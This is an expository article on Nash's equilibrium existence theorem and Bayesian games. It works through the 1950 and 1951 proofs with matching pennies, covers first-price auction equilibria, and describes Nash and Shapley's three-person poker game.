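# Nash's existence theorem and equilibrium in games with private types, from finite games to auctions

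## Games, private types and auctions: the terms needed

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and each person's gain depends on what the others do. Nash's existence theorem is the result that every game with finitely many players and finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium. An equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It may require players to choose their actions at random. The mathematician John Nash published a first proof in 1950 and an improved one in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

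John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already built a theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Auctions do not fit that description, because they can create value by moving an object to the buyer who can make the best use of it, as *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) points out. Bidders also rarely know what the object is worth to their rivals. The economist John Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967) presents a method for analyzing games with such private information, and Nash's theorem then applies if everything in the game is finite. In many auctions, though, values and bids can be any amount in a range, and a bidder who raises a losing bid by a cent may win. Nash's theorem does not cover such games, and some of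 them have no equilibrium.

### Finite games and Nash equilibrium

A finite game has a finite set of players, each with a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function. A pure strategy is one definite course of action. A player's payoff function assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies, and the player prefers higher numbers. The table below is one of Nash's examples. Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 the column, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

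| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies. Player 1 might play a with probability 1/4 and b with probability 3/4. Playing a pure strategy is the special case in which that strategy has probability 1.

Once players randomize, they compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. Suppose Player 1 uses the mixture just given and Player 2 plays α with probability 3/8 and β with probability 5/8. The two randomize independently, so the cell (a, α) has probability 1/4 × 3/8 = 3/32. The cells (a, β), (b, α) and (b, β) have probabilities 5/32, 9/32 and 15/32. Player 1's expected payoff is (3 × 1 − 5 × 1 − 9 × 4 + 15 × 2)/32 = −1/4. Player 2's is also −1/4.

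A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against particular strategies of the others. Player 1's best response to α is a, which gives 1, while b gives −4. The best response to β is b. Both rows give −1/4 against Player 2's mixture of 3/8 and 5/8, so each row is a best response, and so is every mixture of the two. The payoff from a mixture is an average of the payoffs from its pure strategies, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A strategy is therefore a best response if no pure strategy gives a higher expected payoff against the same strategies of the others.

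A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that each is a best response to the others. In symbols, write $s_i$ for player $i$'s strategy, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else and $p_i$ for player $i$'s expected payoff. The profile $s$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every alternative strategy $r_i$,

$$p_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \ge p_i(r_i, s_{-i}).$$

The game in the table has three equilibria: (a, α), (b, β) and the pair of mixtures above. The definition considers deviations by only one player at a time. Nash assumed that players act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions, so two players may well both gain by changing their strategies together at an equilibrium.

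### Private types

Harsanyi's example of private information is a pair of competitors who set prices without knowing each other's costs. Each competitor's best price depends on a guess about the other's costs, a guess about the other's guess, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced this chain of guesses with a lottery. Before anyone acts, the lottery draws a type for each player from a probability distribution that they all know. Each player then sees only their own type, which represents everything they privately know.

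The result is a Bayesian game. In *Bayesian Games*, Endriss (2024) defines it by its players, each player's possible actions and types, a prior (the probability distribution over combinations of types), and payoffs that depend on everyone's actions and types. A pure strategy is now a plan that assigns an action to each of the player's possible types. A mixed strategy can be a plan that assigns each type a probability distribution over actions.

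A common prior is a prior that all players share. *Bayesian Games* (2025), a set of lecture notes from Brown University, calls this a strong assumption, because any difference in beliefs must then come from a difference in information. Players with subjective priors start from different distributions, so two bidders can disagree about a third bidder's likely value before either has learned anything.

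A player can evaluate a plan at two stages. Ex ante, before learning their own type, the player averages over all players' types, including their own. At the interim stage, the player knows their own type and averages only over the others' types, using probabilities conditional on it. This conditioning matters when types are correlated. Suppose two bidders each have a low or a high value. Both values are low with probability 0.4, both are high with probability 0.4, and each of the two unequal combinations has probability 0.1. Ex ante, each bidder thinks the rival has a high value with probability 0.5. A bidder who learns that their own value is high revises this to 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

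One of Endriss's games illustrates both the ex ante and interim stages. Player 1 decides whether to fight Player 2, who is weak or strong and alone knows which. Suppose the two types are equally likely and Player 1 fights. Fighting back gives a weak Player 2 −2 and a strong one 1, while declining gives either type −1. Ex ante, the plan "fight only if strong" has an expected payoff of ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0, compared with −½ for "always fight". At the interim stage, each type compares its own payoffs: the weak type prefers −1 to −2, and the strong type prefers 1 to −1.

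A Bayes-Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that no type of any player gains by deviating at the interim stage. With $\sigma_i(t_i)$ for what player $i$ does when the type is $t_i$, and $U_i$ for the interim expected payoff, the condition is that

$$U_i(\sigma_i(t_i), \sigma_{-i}; t_i) \ge U_i(a, \sigma_{-i}; t_i)$$

for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every action $a$. In the fighting game, both types of Player 2 pass this test under "fight only if strong". Player 1 passes it too: against that plan fighting pays 2 if the opponent is weak and −2 if strong, an average of 0, while holding back pays 0 or −1, an average of −½. The two strategies together are a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

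An ex ante definition would select the same strategies here. A plan's ex ante payoff is a weighted sum with one term for each type, and each term depends only on the plan's action for that type, so the best plan is also best for each type. This fails only for types of probability zero, which add nothing to the sum. Endriss uses the ex ante form to turn a finite Bayesian game into an ordinary finite game. The agent form also produces an ordinary finite game, but at the interim stage, by treating every type of every player as a separate player.

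### Values, bids and ties

In an auction, the types usually describe what the object is worth. Values are private if each bidder's value depends only on that bidder's own type, as it might for someone who buys a painting to look at it. Values are interdependent if a bidder's value also depends on what other bidders know. The Royal Swedish Academy's example is the lease of an unexplored oil field. Each company commissions its own geological tests, and any of them would revise its estimate after seeing a rival's results. The general model in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) allows a winner's payoff to depend on personal taste, other people's preferences and the qualities of the object.

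Private values can be correlated rather than statistically independent. In the example with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, each bidder's value is evidence about the other's, but a bidder who learns the rival's value has no reason to change their own.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With private values, each bidder can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them, whatever the others do. Suppose the object is worth 10 to a bidder. If the best rival bid is 8, a bid of 10 wins and gains 2, which a bid of 7 would miss. If the best rival bid is 12, winning would require a bid of at least 12 and would mean paying 2 more than the object is worth. It is an equilibrium for every bidder to follow this rule, so proving that one exists does not require a deep theorem.

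In a first-price auction the bids are also sealed, but the winner pays their own bid. Bidding the full value guarantees a gain of zero, so bidders shade their bids below their values. A lower bid means a lower price but a smaller chance of winning, so the best bid depends on what the bidder expects the others to do. Because no single bid is best against all rival strategies, it is not obvious that an equilibrium exists.

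The rules must also settle ties. Under the uniform tie-breaking rule, the standard one in research on first-price auctions, according to *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (2021), chance picks the winner from the highest bidders with equal probabilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the resulting payoff compactly in *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors*. If $h$ bidders share the highest bid, each of them has an expected payoff of

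$$\frac{v_i - b_i}{h},$$

where $v_i$ is the bidder's value and $b_i$ the bid. Everyone else gets zero. The formula assumes risk-neutral bidders, who care only about their average gain in money.

Suppose three bidders with values 10, 8 and 5 bid 6, 6 and 4. The first two tie for the highest bid, so $h = 2$. Their expected payoffs are (10 − 6)/2 = 2 and (8 − 6)/2 = 1, and the third bidder gets nothing. If the first bidder bids 6.01 instead, that bidder wins for certain and the payoff jumps from 2 to 3.99. A bid of 5.99 would reduce it to zero.

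### Existence, uniqueness and computation

An existence theorem shows that every game meeting certain conditions has at least one equilibrium of a certain kind. The kind of equilibrium also matters. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* that a first-price auction with finitely many values and bids always has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies but may have none in pure strategies.

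Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but a game can have more, and the game in the table has three. Guaranteeing exactly one takes stronger assumptions. One method, which *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) traces to Mason and Valentinyi, uses a contraction mapping, a transformation that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. On a suitable space, a contraction mapping leaves exactly one point unmoved. If best responses form a contraction mapping on such a space, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

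An equilibrium can also be bad for every player. In the mixed equilibrium of the game in the table, each player's expected payoff is −1/4, although both would get a positive payoff at (a, α) or (b, β). Another of Nash's examples has only one equilibrium, in which each player gets −1, although a different pair of strategies would give each of them 1. That pair is not an equilibrium because either player could switch and get 10 at the other's expense.

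Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when a theorem guarantees that one exists. Nash solved a three-player poker game with one-card hands by ruling out most of the possible moves and then solving a system of equations for the four remaining probabilities. One of them was (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308, which no fraction equals exactly. Equilibrium probabilities can be irrational like this, which is one reason computer scientists often look for approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a stated small amount by changing strategy alone. Nash expected that much more complex games might be solvable only by approximate methods.

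An equilibrium can be guaranteed to exist even when nobody knows a fast general method for finding it. For first-price auctions with finitely many bids and correlated values, Chen and colleagues proved that computing even an approximate mixed equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but have no known fast general method, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. A pure equilibrium may not exist in these auctions. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

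An auction that is not finite may not have an equilibrium. If values can lie anywhere in an interval, a strategy must specify a bid for infinitely many types, so Nash's theorem no longer applies directly. If bids can be any amount, a bidder may have no best response. In the example above, the bidder with value 10 faces rival bids of 6 and 4. If bids must be whole numbers, the best bid is 7, which earns 3. When any amount is allowed, a bid of 6.01 earns 3.99 and a bid of 6.001 earns 3.999, and every winning bid above 6 is worse than some slightly lower one.

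Neither Nash's theorem nor Glicksberg's 1952 extension of it to infinite strategy sets with continuous payoffs applies when payoffs jump in this way, as Reny (2020) explains in *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*. Later theorems guarantee an equilibrium for many such games under further conditions, which can include a tie-breaking rule. *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auction with Discrete Value Distributions* (2019), which combines finitely many values with unrestricted bids, needs an assumption about ties to guarantee an equilibrium. The question is which combinations of finite or infinite sets of types and bids guarantee an equilibrium, whether it is pure or mixed, and how much depends on the treatment of ties.

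## Matching pennies: how Nash's theorem is proved

Baez's *Game Theory (Part 13)* describes matching pennies as a game in which two players each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their pennies at the same moment. One player wins the other's penny if the two match, and the other player wins if they differ. In the table below, the player who wants a match chooses the row.

| | Heads | Tails |
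|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in every cell the player who loses a penny would have won one by turning their own coin over, a gain of 2. From heads-heads, the column player would switch to tails, and then the row player would too. The column player would then switch back to heads, and the row player would do the same, which returns them to heads-heads.

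Now let the players randomize. Write $x$ for the probability that the row player shows heads and $y$ for the probability that the column player does. Heads then pays the row player $y - (1-y) = 2y - 1$, and tails pays $1 - 2y$. The row player's expected payoff is

$$(2x-1)(2y-1),$$

and the column player's is the negative of this. If $y = 1/2$, the row player gets zero whatever $x$ is, so $x = 1/2$ is a best response. The same holds for the column player when $x = 1/2$. Each player mixing half and half is therefore an equilibrium.

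This is also the only equilibrium. If $y$ were above 1/2, the row player's only best response would be to play heads for certain. The column player's only best response to that is to play tails for certain, which would make $y$ zero, a contradiction. Similar arguments rule out $y$ below 1/2 and any $x$ other than 1/2.

Matching pennies is a two-person zero-sum game, the kind covered by von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, points out that for such games von Neumann's theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. Nash's theorem covers any finite number of players and any payoffs. Its proofs treat a profile of mixed strategies as a point in space, which in matching pennies is a point $(x, y)$ in the unit square. Each proof constructs a map from the space to itself that leaves a point in place exactly when it is an equilibrium.

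### Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems

A fixed point of a map is a point that the map sends to itself. Brouwer's theorem gives conditions under which there must be one. Let $K$ be a nonempty set in ordinary Euclidean space that is closed, bounded and convex. Closed means that $K$ contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points, and convex means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. If $f$ is a continuous function from $K$ to $K$, then

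$$f(z) = z \quad \text{for some } z \text{ in } K.$$

When $K$ is the interval from 0 to 1, the difference $f(z) - z$ is at least zero at $z = 0$ and at most zero at $z = 1$. The difference is continuous, so it equals zero at some point in the interval, and there $f(z) = z$.

If any one of the conditions is dropped, a fixed point may not exist. The map $z + 1$ has no fixed point on the whole number line, which is unbounded. The map $z/2$ has none on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, because that set is not closed and leaves out 0, the only point the map would fix. A quarter turn moves every point of a circle, which is not convex. And if $f$ sends every number below 1/2 in the interval from 0 to 1 to 1 and every other number to 0, it has no fixed point because it is not continuous at 1/2.

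In higher dimensions the proof needs a combinatorial idea. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, give one that works for a simplex, which is a triangle or its counterpart in any number of dimensions. For a triangle, we number the corners 1, 2 and 3 and describe each point $v$ by three nonnegative coordinates, one for each corner, that add up to 1. The coordinates of $f(v)$ also add up to 1, so $f$ cannot raise every positive coordinate of $v$. We then cut the triangle into small triangles and label each of their corners with the number of a positive coordinate that $f$ does not raise.

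Sperner's lemma then guarantees a small triangle with all three labels. The proof treats every edge with labels 1 and 2 as a door. Corner 1 of the big triangle has only one positive coordinate, so its label is 1, and likewise the label of corner 2 is 2. Only labels 1 and 2 can occur along the side between them, so the label changes an odd number of times and this side has an odd number of doors. The other two sides have none. A walk enters the big triangle through one of these outside doors. A small triangle with all three labels has exactly one door, so a walk that enters it ends there. Any other small triangle with a door has exactly two, so the walk continues through the second one. A walk that leaves the big triangle uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk must end inside, in a small triangle with all three labels.

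The proof then cuts the big triangle more and more finely. Because the big triangle is closed and bounded, some sequence of these fully labeled small triangles converges to a single point $z$. By continuity, $f$ raises none of the coordinates of $z$. It cannot lower any either, because the coordinates would then sum to less than 1, so $f(z) = z$.

A player's mixed strategies form a simplex, but the profiles of a game form a product of simplexes. In matching pennies, each player has a line segment, and the product is a square. Jiang and Leyton-Brown put the square inside a triangle and stretch it along rays from an interior point until it fills the triangle. The stretching is continuous and reversible, so Brouwer's theorem holds for the square too. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of the whole chain of reasoning in the proof language Lean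 4. It derives Brouwer's theorem from a combinatorial theorem of Scarf's, extends it to products of simplexes, and then proves Nash's theorem.

Kakutani's theorem is about maps that send each point to a set of points. Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, was looking for a result that would imply von Neumann's theorems on games and mathematical economics. Let $K$ be as before, and let $\Phi$ assign to each point $z$ of $K$ a nonempty, closed and convex subset $\Phi(z)$ of $K$. Suppose also that $\Phi$ has a closed graph:

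$$\text{if } z_n \to z,\; w_n \to w \text{ and } w_n \in \Phi(z_n) \text{ for every } n, \text{ then } w \in \Phi(z).$$

Then some point belongs to its own set, so that $z \in \Phi(z)$. Kakutani's main statement is for a simplex. *A History of the Nash Equilibrium Theorem in the Fixed Point Theory* (Park, 2011) also gives his corollary for any bounded, closed and convex set in Euclidean space, which covers a product of simplexes. Brouwer's theorem is the special case in which each set $\Phi(z)$ contains a single point.

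### The 1950 proof

Nash's first proof is less than a page long. One profile *counters* another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the set of all profiles that counter $s$. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles with $s \in \Phi(s)$.

In matching pennies, the row player's best responses depend on $y$ alone:

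$$x = 1 \text{ if } y > \tfrac12, \qquad x = 0 \text{ if } y < \tfrac12, \qquad \text{any } x \text{ from 0 to 1 if } y = \tfrac12.$$

The column player wants a mismatch, so their best response is $y = 0$ if $x$ is above 1/2, $y = 1$ if $x$ is below 1/2, and any $y$ if $x$ equals 1/2. At (3/4, 3/4), for example, $\Phi$ contains only (1, 0). At (3/4, 1/2) it is the edge of the square where $y = 0$. At (1/2, 1/2) it is the entire square.

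The proof has to check Kakutani's conditions for every finite game.

*The sets are nonempty.* A player with finitely many pure strategies has one whose payoff is at least as high as any other's, and no mixture can give a higher payoff.

*The sets are convex.* Every mixture of best responses is a best response, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities.

*The graph is closed.* Suppose $s^n$ converges to $s$, $r^n$ converges to $r$, and $r^n$ counters $s^n$ for every $n$. For each player $i$ and each alternative strategy $t_i$,

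$$p_i(r_i^n, s_{-i}^n) \ge p_i(t_i, s_{-i}^n).$$

Expected payoffs are continuous in the probabilities, so the inequality still holds in the limit, and $r$ counters $s$. In matching pennies, heads is the row player's best response whenever $y$ is above 1/2, and it is still a best response when $y$ falls to 1/2. The same is true of tails as $y$ rises to 1/2 from below. The closed graph condition therefore requires the set of best responses at 1/2 to contain both pure strategies, and convexity requires it to contain every mixture of them.

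Because the graph is closed, each set is also closed, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The theorem therefore gives a profile that counters itself, which is an equilibrium. Nash credits the mathematician David Gale with suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem to simplify the proof.

Matching pennies also shows why the sets have to be convex. If we keep only the pure best responses for both players, the row player's set at $y = 1/2$ is {0, 1} instead of the whole interval. The sets are still nonempty and the graph is still closed. But the sets $\Phi$ assigns contain only corners of the square, so a fixed point would have to be a corner. No corner is an equilibrium, so there is no fixed point.

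### The 1951 proof

Nash's second proof uses Brouwer's theorem directly, so it needs a continuous map that sends each profile to a single profile. Nash's map moves each player's strategy part of the way toward the pure strategies that would give a higher payoff than the player gets now. A map that picks a best response would not be continuous, because in matching pennies the row player's best response jumps from tails to heads as $y$ passes 1/2.

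Let $s$ be a profile. Write $p_i(s)$ for player $i$'s current expected payoff and $p_{i\alpha}(s)$ for what the player would get by switching to pure strategy $\alpha$ while the others stay put. The gain from $\alpha$ is

$$\varphi_{i\alpha}(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; p_{i\alpha}(s) - p_i(s)\bigr).$$

A pure strategy that would pay less than the current mixture has a gain of zero, not a negative one. If $c_{i\alpha}$ is the probability that player $i$ now gives to $\alpha$, the new probability is

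$$c'_{i\alpha} = \frac{c_{i\alpha} + \varphi_{i\alpha}(s)}{1 + \sum_\beta \varphi_{i\beta}(s)}.$$

The numerators add up to 1 plus the sum of the gains, so dividing each by that total makes the new probabilities add up to 1. All players change their mixtures at the same time, each responding to the old profile. The map is continuous because the gains are continuous in the probabilities and the denominator is at least 1.

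Suppose the row player always shows heads and the column player shows heads with probability 3/4. The row player's payoff is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. Heads would pay the same 1/2 and tails would pay −1/2, so both gains are zero and the row player goes on showing heads with probability 1. The column player's payoff is −1/2. Heads would pay −1, so its gain is zero. Tails would pay 1, so its gain is 3/2. The new probability of heads is

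$$\frac{3/4 + 0}{1 + 3/2} = \frac{3}{10},$$

and the new probability of tails is (1/4 + 3/2)/(5/2) = 7/10. The map has sent (1, 3/4) to (1, 3/10).

Brouwer's theorem says that this map has a fixed point. It remains to show that the fixed points are exactly the equilibria.

At an equilibrium, no pure strategy has a higher payoff than the player's current mixture, so every gain is zero and the formula returns the old probabilities.

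For the other direction, suppose the map leaves $s$ unchanged, and consider any player. The player's expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies that the player actually uses, meaning those with positive probability. They cannot all pay more than their own average. So the least profitable of them, call it $\alpha$, pays at most $p_i(s)$, and its gain is zero. Because $s$ is a fixed point, the probability of $\alpha$ does not change:

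$$c_{i\alpha} = \frac{c_{i\alpha}}{1 + \sum_\beta \varphi_{i\beta}(s)}.$$

Since $c_{i\alpha}$ is positive, the denominator must be 1, so the player's gains add up to zero. None of them is negative, so each one is zero. This means no pure strategy would give this player a higher payoff, and therefore no mixed strategy would either. The same argument applies to every player, so $s$ is an equilibrium.

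The argument would fail for a pure strategy that the player does not use, because with $c_{i\alpha} = 0$ the equation becomes 0 = 0 and does not restrict the gains. In the worked example, heads is the least profitable strategy that the column player uses. Its gain is zero while the gain from tails is 3/2, so its probability falls from 3/4 to 3/10. The starting point is therefore not a fixed point, even though the row player's strategy did not change.

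### Why repeating the map need not find the equilibrium

It is tempting to read Nash's map as a method of computation: start anywhere, apply it again and again, and wait for the probabilities to settle. In matching pennies they do not. Start at $x = 1/2$ and $y = 3/4$. Heads would pay the row player 1/2 and the current payoff is zero, so the new $x$ is (1/2 + 1/2)/(3/2) = 2/3. The column player gets zero from either side of the coin and stays at 3/4. Further applications give this sequence:

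| Applications | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

After eight applications the players have circled the equilibrium and are back where they began. Starting from (1, 3/4), as in the earlier example, leads toward the same cycle. After seven applications the players are at about (0.66, 0.76), close to the cycle's point (2/3, 3/4).

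Repeated application moves the players away from the equilibrium even if they start near it. Let $a = x - 1/2$ and $b = y - 1/2$ be small. To a first approximation, one application replaces $a$ by $a + b$ and $b$ by $b - a$. The new squared distance from the equilibrium is $(a+b)^2 + (b-a)^2 = 2(a^2 + b^2)$, twice the old one. Each application thus multiplies a small distance by about 1.41, and the players' strategies spiral outward.

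*Dynamics of the Nash Map* (Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007) shows that in games with two players and two strategies each, the repeated map behaves in one of three ways, depending on the game. *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games* (Kitchens, 2008) explains that the map's behavior is trivial in the simplest class, which consists of games with a dominant strategy, one that is better than the alternative whatever the other player does. This class includes the prisoner's dilemma but not matching pennies.

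Smaller steps reduce the problem but don't remove it. Hofbauer, in *Game Dynamics*, multiplies all the gains by a constant before adding them to the mixture. If the constant is small, the players in matching pennies end up circling the equilibrium on a small closed curve whose radius is roughly proportional to the constant. A path that starts near the equilibrium converges to it only in the limit, when a differential equation replaces the separate steps.

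A better map would not be guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in every game either. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied rules that update players' mixed strategies based on their current ones, in discrete steps or in continuous time. They proved that for some games, every such rule has starting points from which play does not end at a Nash equilibrium. Nash's proof is unaffected because it only needs a fixed point to exist.

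### What each assumption contributes

Mixing makes the set of profiles convex. Without it, matching pennies has only four isolated profiles, the corners of the square, so neither fixed-point theorem applies. The game then has no equilibrium, as we saw from the cycle around the four cells.

Because each player has *finitely many strategies*, the set of profiles is closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, and a best response exists. In a game with infinitely many strategies, two players each name a positive whole number. Whoever names the larger number wins a penny from the other, and a tie pays nothing. This game has no pure equilibrium, because a player who has not won can always name a larger number.

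This game has no equilibrium even when the players can mix. Whatever mixture the rival uses, there is some number $N$ that the rival exceeds with probability less than 0.01. Naming $N + 1$ then wins with probability more than 0.99, which gives an expected payoff of more than 0.98. With a larger $N$, the expected payoff comes as close to 1 as the player likes. In an equilibrium each player would therefore need an expected payoff of at least 1, because otherwise there would be a better number to name. But the two payoffs add up to zero, so they cannot both be at least 1.

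Nash's construction fails in this game. Suppose both players name 5. Each gets zero, and every number above 5 has a gain of 1. The sum of the gains is infinite, so the formula cannot turn them into probabilities. The sequence of pure strategies 1, 2, 3 and so on also has no limit, so the set of strategies lacks the compactness that closed and bounded sets provide in both fixed-point theorems. Glicksberg (1952) extends Nash's theorem to some games with infinite strategy sets.

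*Continuity* holds automatically in a finite game. An expected payoff is a sum of payoffs, each multiplied by the probabilities of the strategies that lead to it, so small changes in the probabilities change the sum only slightly. The 1950 proof uses this to show that the graph is closed, and the 1951 proof to show that the map is continuous.

Both proofs also rely on expected payoffs being linear in a player's own probabilities. Linearity makes sets of best responses convex in the 1950 proof, and in the 1951 proof it ensures that the least profitable strategy in use yields no more than the average. Without linearity, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose that both players in matching pennies dislike randomizing, so that one loses an extra $0.4\,x(1-x)$ and the other an extra $0.4\,y(1-y)$. This loss is 0.1 for a half-and-half mixture and zero for a pure strategy. Payoffs are still continuous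 and the set of profiles is still a square, but against any strategy of the rival, some pure strategy now beats every genuine mixture. An equilibrium would therefore have to be pure, and the pure profiles still fail for the same reason as before, so this game has no equilibrium.

The theorem does not require payoffs to be exactly linear. Park quotes a 1966 version by the mathematician Ky Fan that requires only quasiconcavity, which means that for any payoff level, the set of a player's own strategies that reach at least that level is convex when the other players' strategies are fixed. The game with a cost of randomizing violates this condition. Against a rival who plays heads and tails with equal probability, heads and tails each give a payoff of 0, while an equal mixture of the two gives −0.1.

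### Equilibria that respect the symmetries of a game

The second theorem in Nash's 1951 paper is that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium. A symmetry of a game is a rearrangement of the pure strategies that preserves payoffs. It may also exchange players, along with their payoffs, as long as all of one player's strategies go to the same player. A profile is symmetric if every symmetry of the game leaves it unchanged. Nash credits Gale with suggesting the study of symmetric games.

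Exchanging heads and tails for both players at once is a symmetry of matching pennies, because it doesn't change whether the coins match and so doesn't change any payoff. The exchange turns $x$ into $1 - x$ and $y$ into $1 - y$. A symmetric profile must therefore have $x = 1 - x$ and $y = 1 - y$, so the only one is (1/2, 1/2). Since the theorem guarantees a symmetric equilibrium, we know without calculating payoffs that (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

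The proof applies Brouwer's theorem only to the symmetric profiles. At least one always exists, because if each player gives equal probability to all their own pure strategies, every symmetry leaves the resulting profile unchanged. The average of two symmetric profiles is symmetric, and so is the limit of a sequence of them, so the set of symmetric profiles is closed and convex.

It remains to show that Nash's map sends symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. The map's formula uses only probabilities and payoffs, not the names of the strategies or players, so renaming before applying the map gives the same result as renaming afterward. In the worked example, the map sent (1, 3/4) to (1, 3/10). Exchanging heads and tails at the start gives (0, 1/4), which the map sends to (0, 7/10), the old result with heads and tails exchanged. If renaming does not change a profile, it therefore does not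 change the profile that the map produces from it. By Brouwer's theorem, the map then has a fixed point among the symmetric profiles, and this fixed point is an equilibrium.

The same property explains the cycle of eight. Matching pennies has another symmetry, which exchanges the players and turns over one of the coins, rotating the square by a quarter turn around its center. Two applications of Nash's map take (1/2, 3/4) to (3/4, 1/2), which is such a quarter turn. Each further pair of applications must then rotate the point by another quarter turn, so it returns to its start after four pairs, or eight applications.

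A game can also have asymmetric equilibria, and they may be better for everyone. In another of Nash's examples, both players get 1 if they choose corresponding strategies and −10 if they do not. Both ways of coordinating are equilibria, but renaming the strategies turns each into the other, so neither is symmetric. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players play each strategy with probability 1/2, and each has an expected payoff of −4.5.

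## An inspector and a traveller: equilibrium when types are private

Nash's 1951 paper also contains a three-player poker game in which each player has to bet without knowing the others' cards. The existence theorem still covers this game, because everyone knows the odds of each deal and can average over the deals.

### Nash's poker game

Nash's game uses a large deck with equal numbers of high and low cards. Each of the three players antes two chips and gets one card, which nobody else sees. They then take turns either passing or opening with a bet of two more chips. Once someone opens, each of the others, including any who passed earlier, either calls with two chips or folds and loses the ante. If all three pass, they take back their antes. Otherwise the highest card among those who bet wins the pot, and players who tie split it equally.

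Nash and Shapley, in *A Simple Three-Person Poker Game* (1950), count 81 pure strategies for the first player, 100 for the second and 256 for the third. With a given card, the first player can either open at once or pass. A player who passes must decide whether to call in each of three later situations: the second player opened and the third folded, the second opened and the third called, or the third opened. That makes 1 + 2³ = 9 ways to play each card, and 9² = 81 strategies for the two possible cards. The three players' pure strategies can be combined in about two million ways. The payoffs for each combination are averages over the eight equally likely deals, so this is an ordinary finite game.

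The game has exactly one equilibrium. Four of its probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1:

| Player | Card | Decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | High | Open | 0.308 |
| Second | High | Open after a pass | 0.826 |
| Second | Low | Open after a pass | 0.044 |
| Third | Low | Open after two passes | 0.635 |

The players do not randomize any other decision. Nobody calls with a low card, the first player never opens with one, and a player with a high card always bets at the last opportunity. With a high card, the first player therefore passes about 69% of the time and then calls if someone else opens. This tactic, known in poker as sandbagging, is a defense against the third player's bluffs. When the first two players pass, a bluff by the third wins four chips if all three cards are low but loses four if the first player has a high card.

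The expected payoffs are −0.147, −0.096 and 0.243 chips per hand. Nash and Shapley attribute the third player's advantage to being able to end the hand at no cost by passing after the other two have passed.

The existence theorem also helped Nash and Shapley find the equilibrium. For each betting probability, they worked out what must hold if the player cannot gain by changing that probability alone. A combination that meets all these conditions might still not be an equilibrium, because a player might gain by changing several probabilities together. But only one combination met them all, and an equilibrium has to exist, so that combination must be the equilibrium. This uniqueness depends on the stakes. When the ante is about 1.04 times the bet, Nash and Shapley found a family of equilibria, in which the third player's expected payoff ranges from 0.1230 to 0.1301 times the ante.

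### Types that include beliefs

Unlike poker players, who know the composition of the deck, the two price-setting competitors in Harsanyi's example have no known distribution to start from. Each must guess the other's costs and beliefs, including the other's beliefs about those guesses, and so on without end.

Harsanyi solved this by including beliefs in a player's type. A type determines both what the player privately knows about payoffs and the probabilities the player assigns to the other players' types. Two types can have the same payoffs and differ only in their beliefs. Peck, in lecture notes at Ohio State University, gives the example of an auction in which every bidder has learned all the values but does not know whether the others have too.

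This definition determines the whole chain of guesses. Suppose a type of the first competitor thinks the second is equally likely to be of type A or type B. Each of those types has known costs and known beliefs about the first competitor, so the first competitor has beliefs about both the second's costs and the second's beliefs. Every later step follows in the same way from the finite list of types and probabilities.

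Players may also be unsure which actions the others can take. Harsanyi treats an action that is unavailable to a type as available but with a payoff so low that the type never chooses it. All types of a player can then have the same set of actions, and only their payoffs and beliefs differ.

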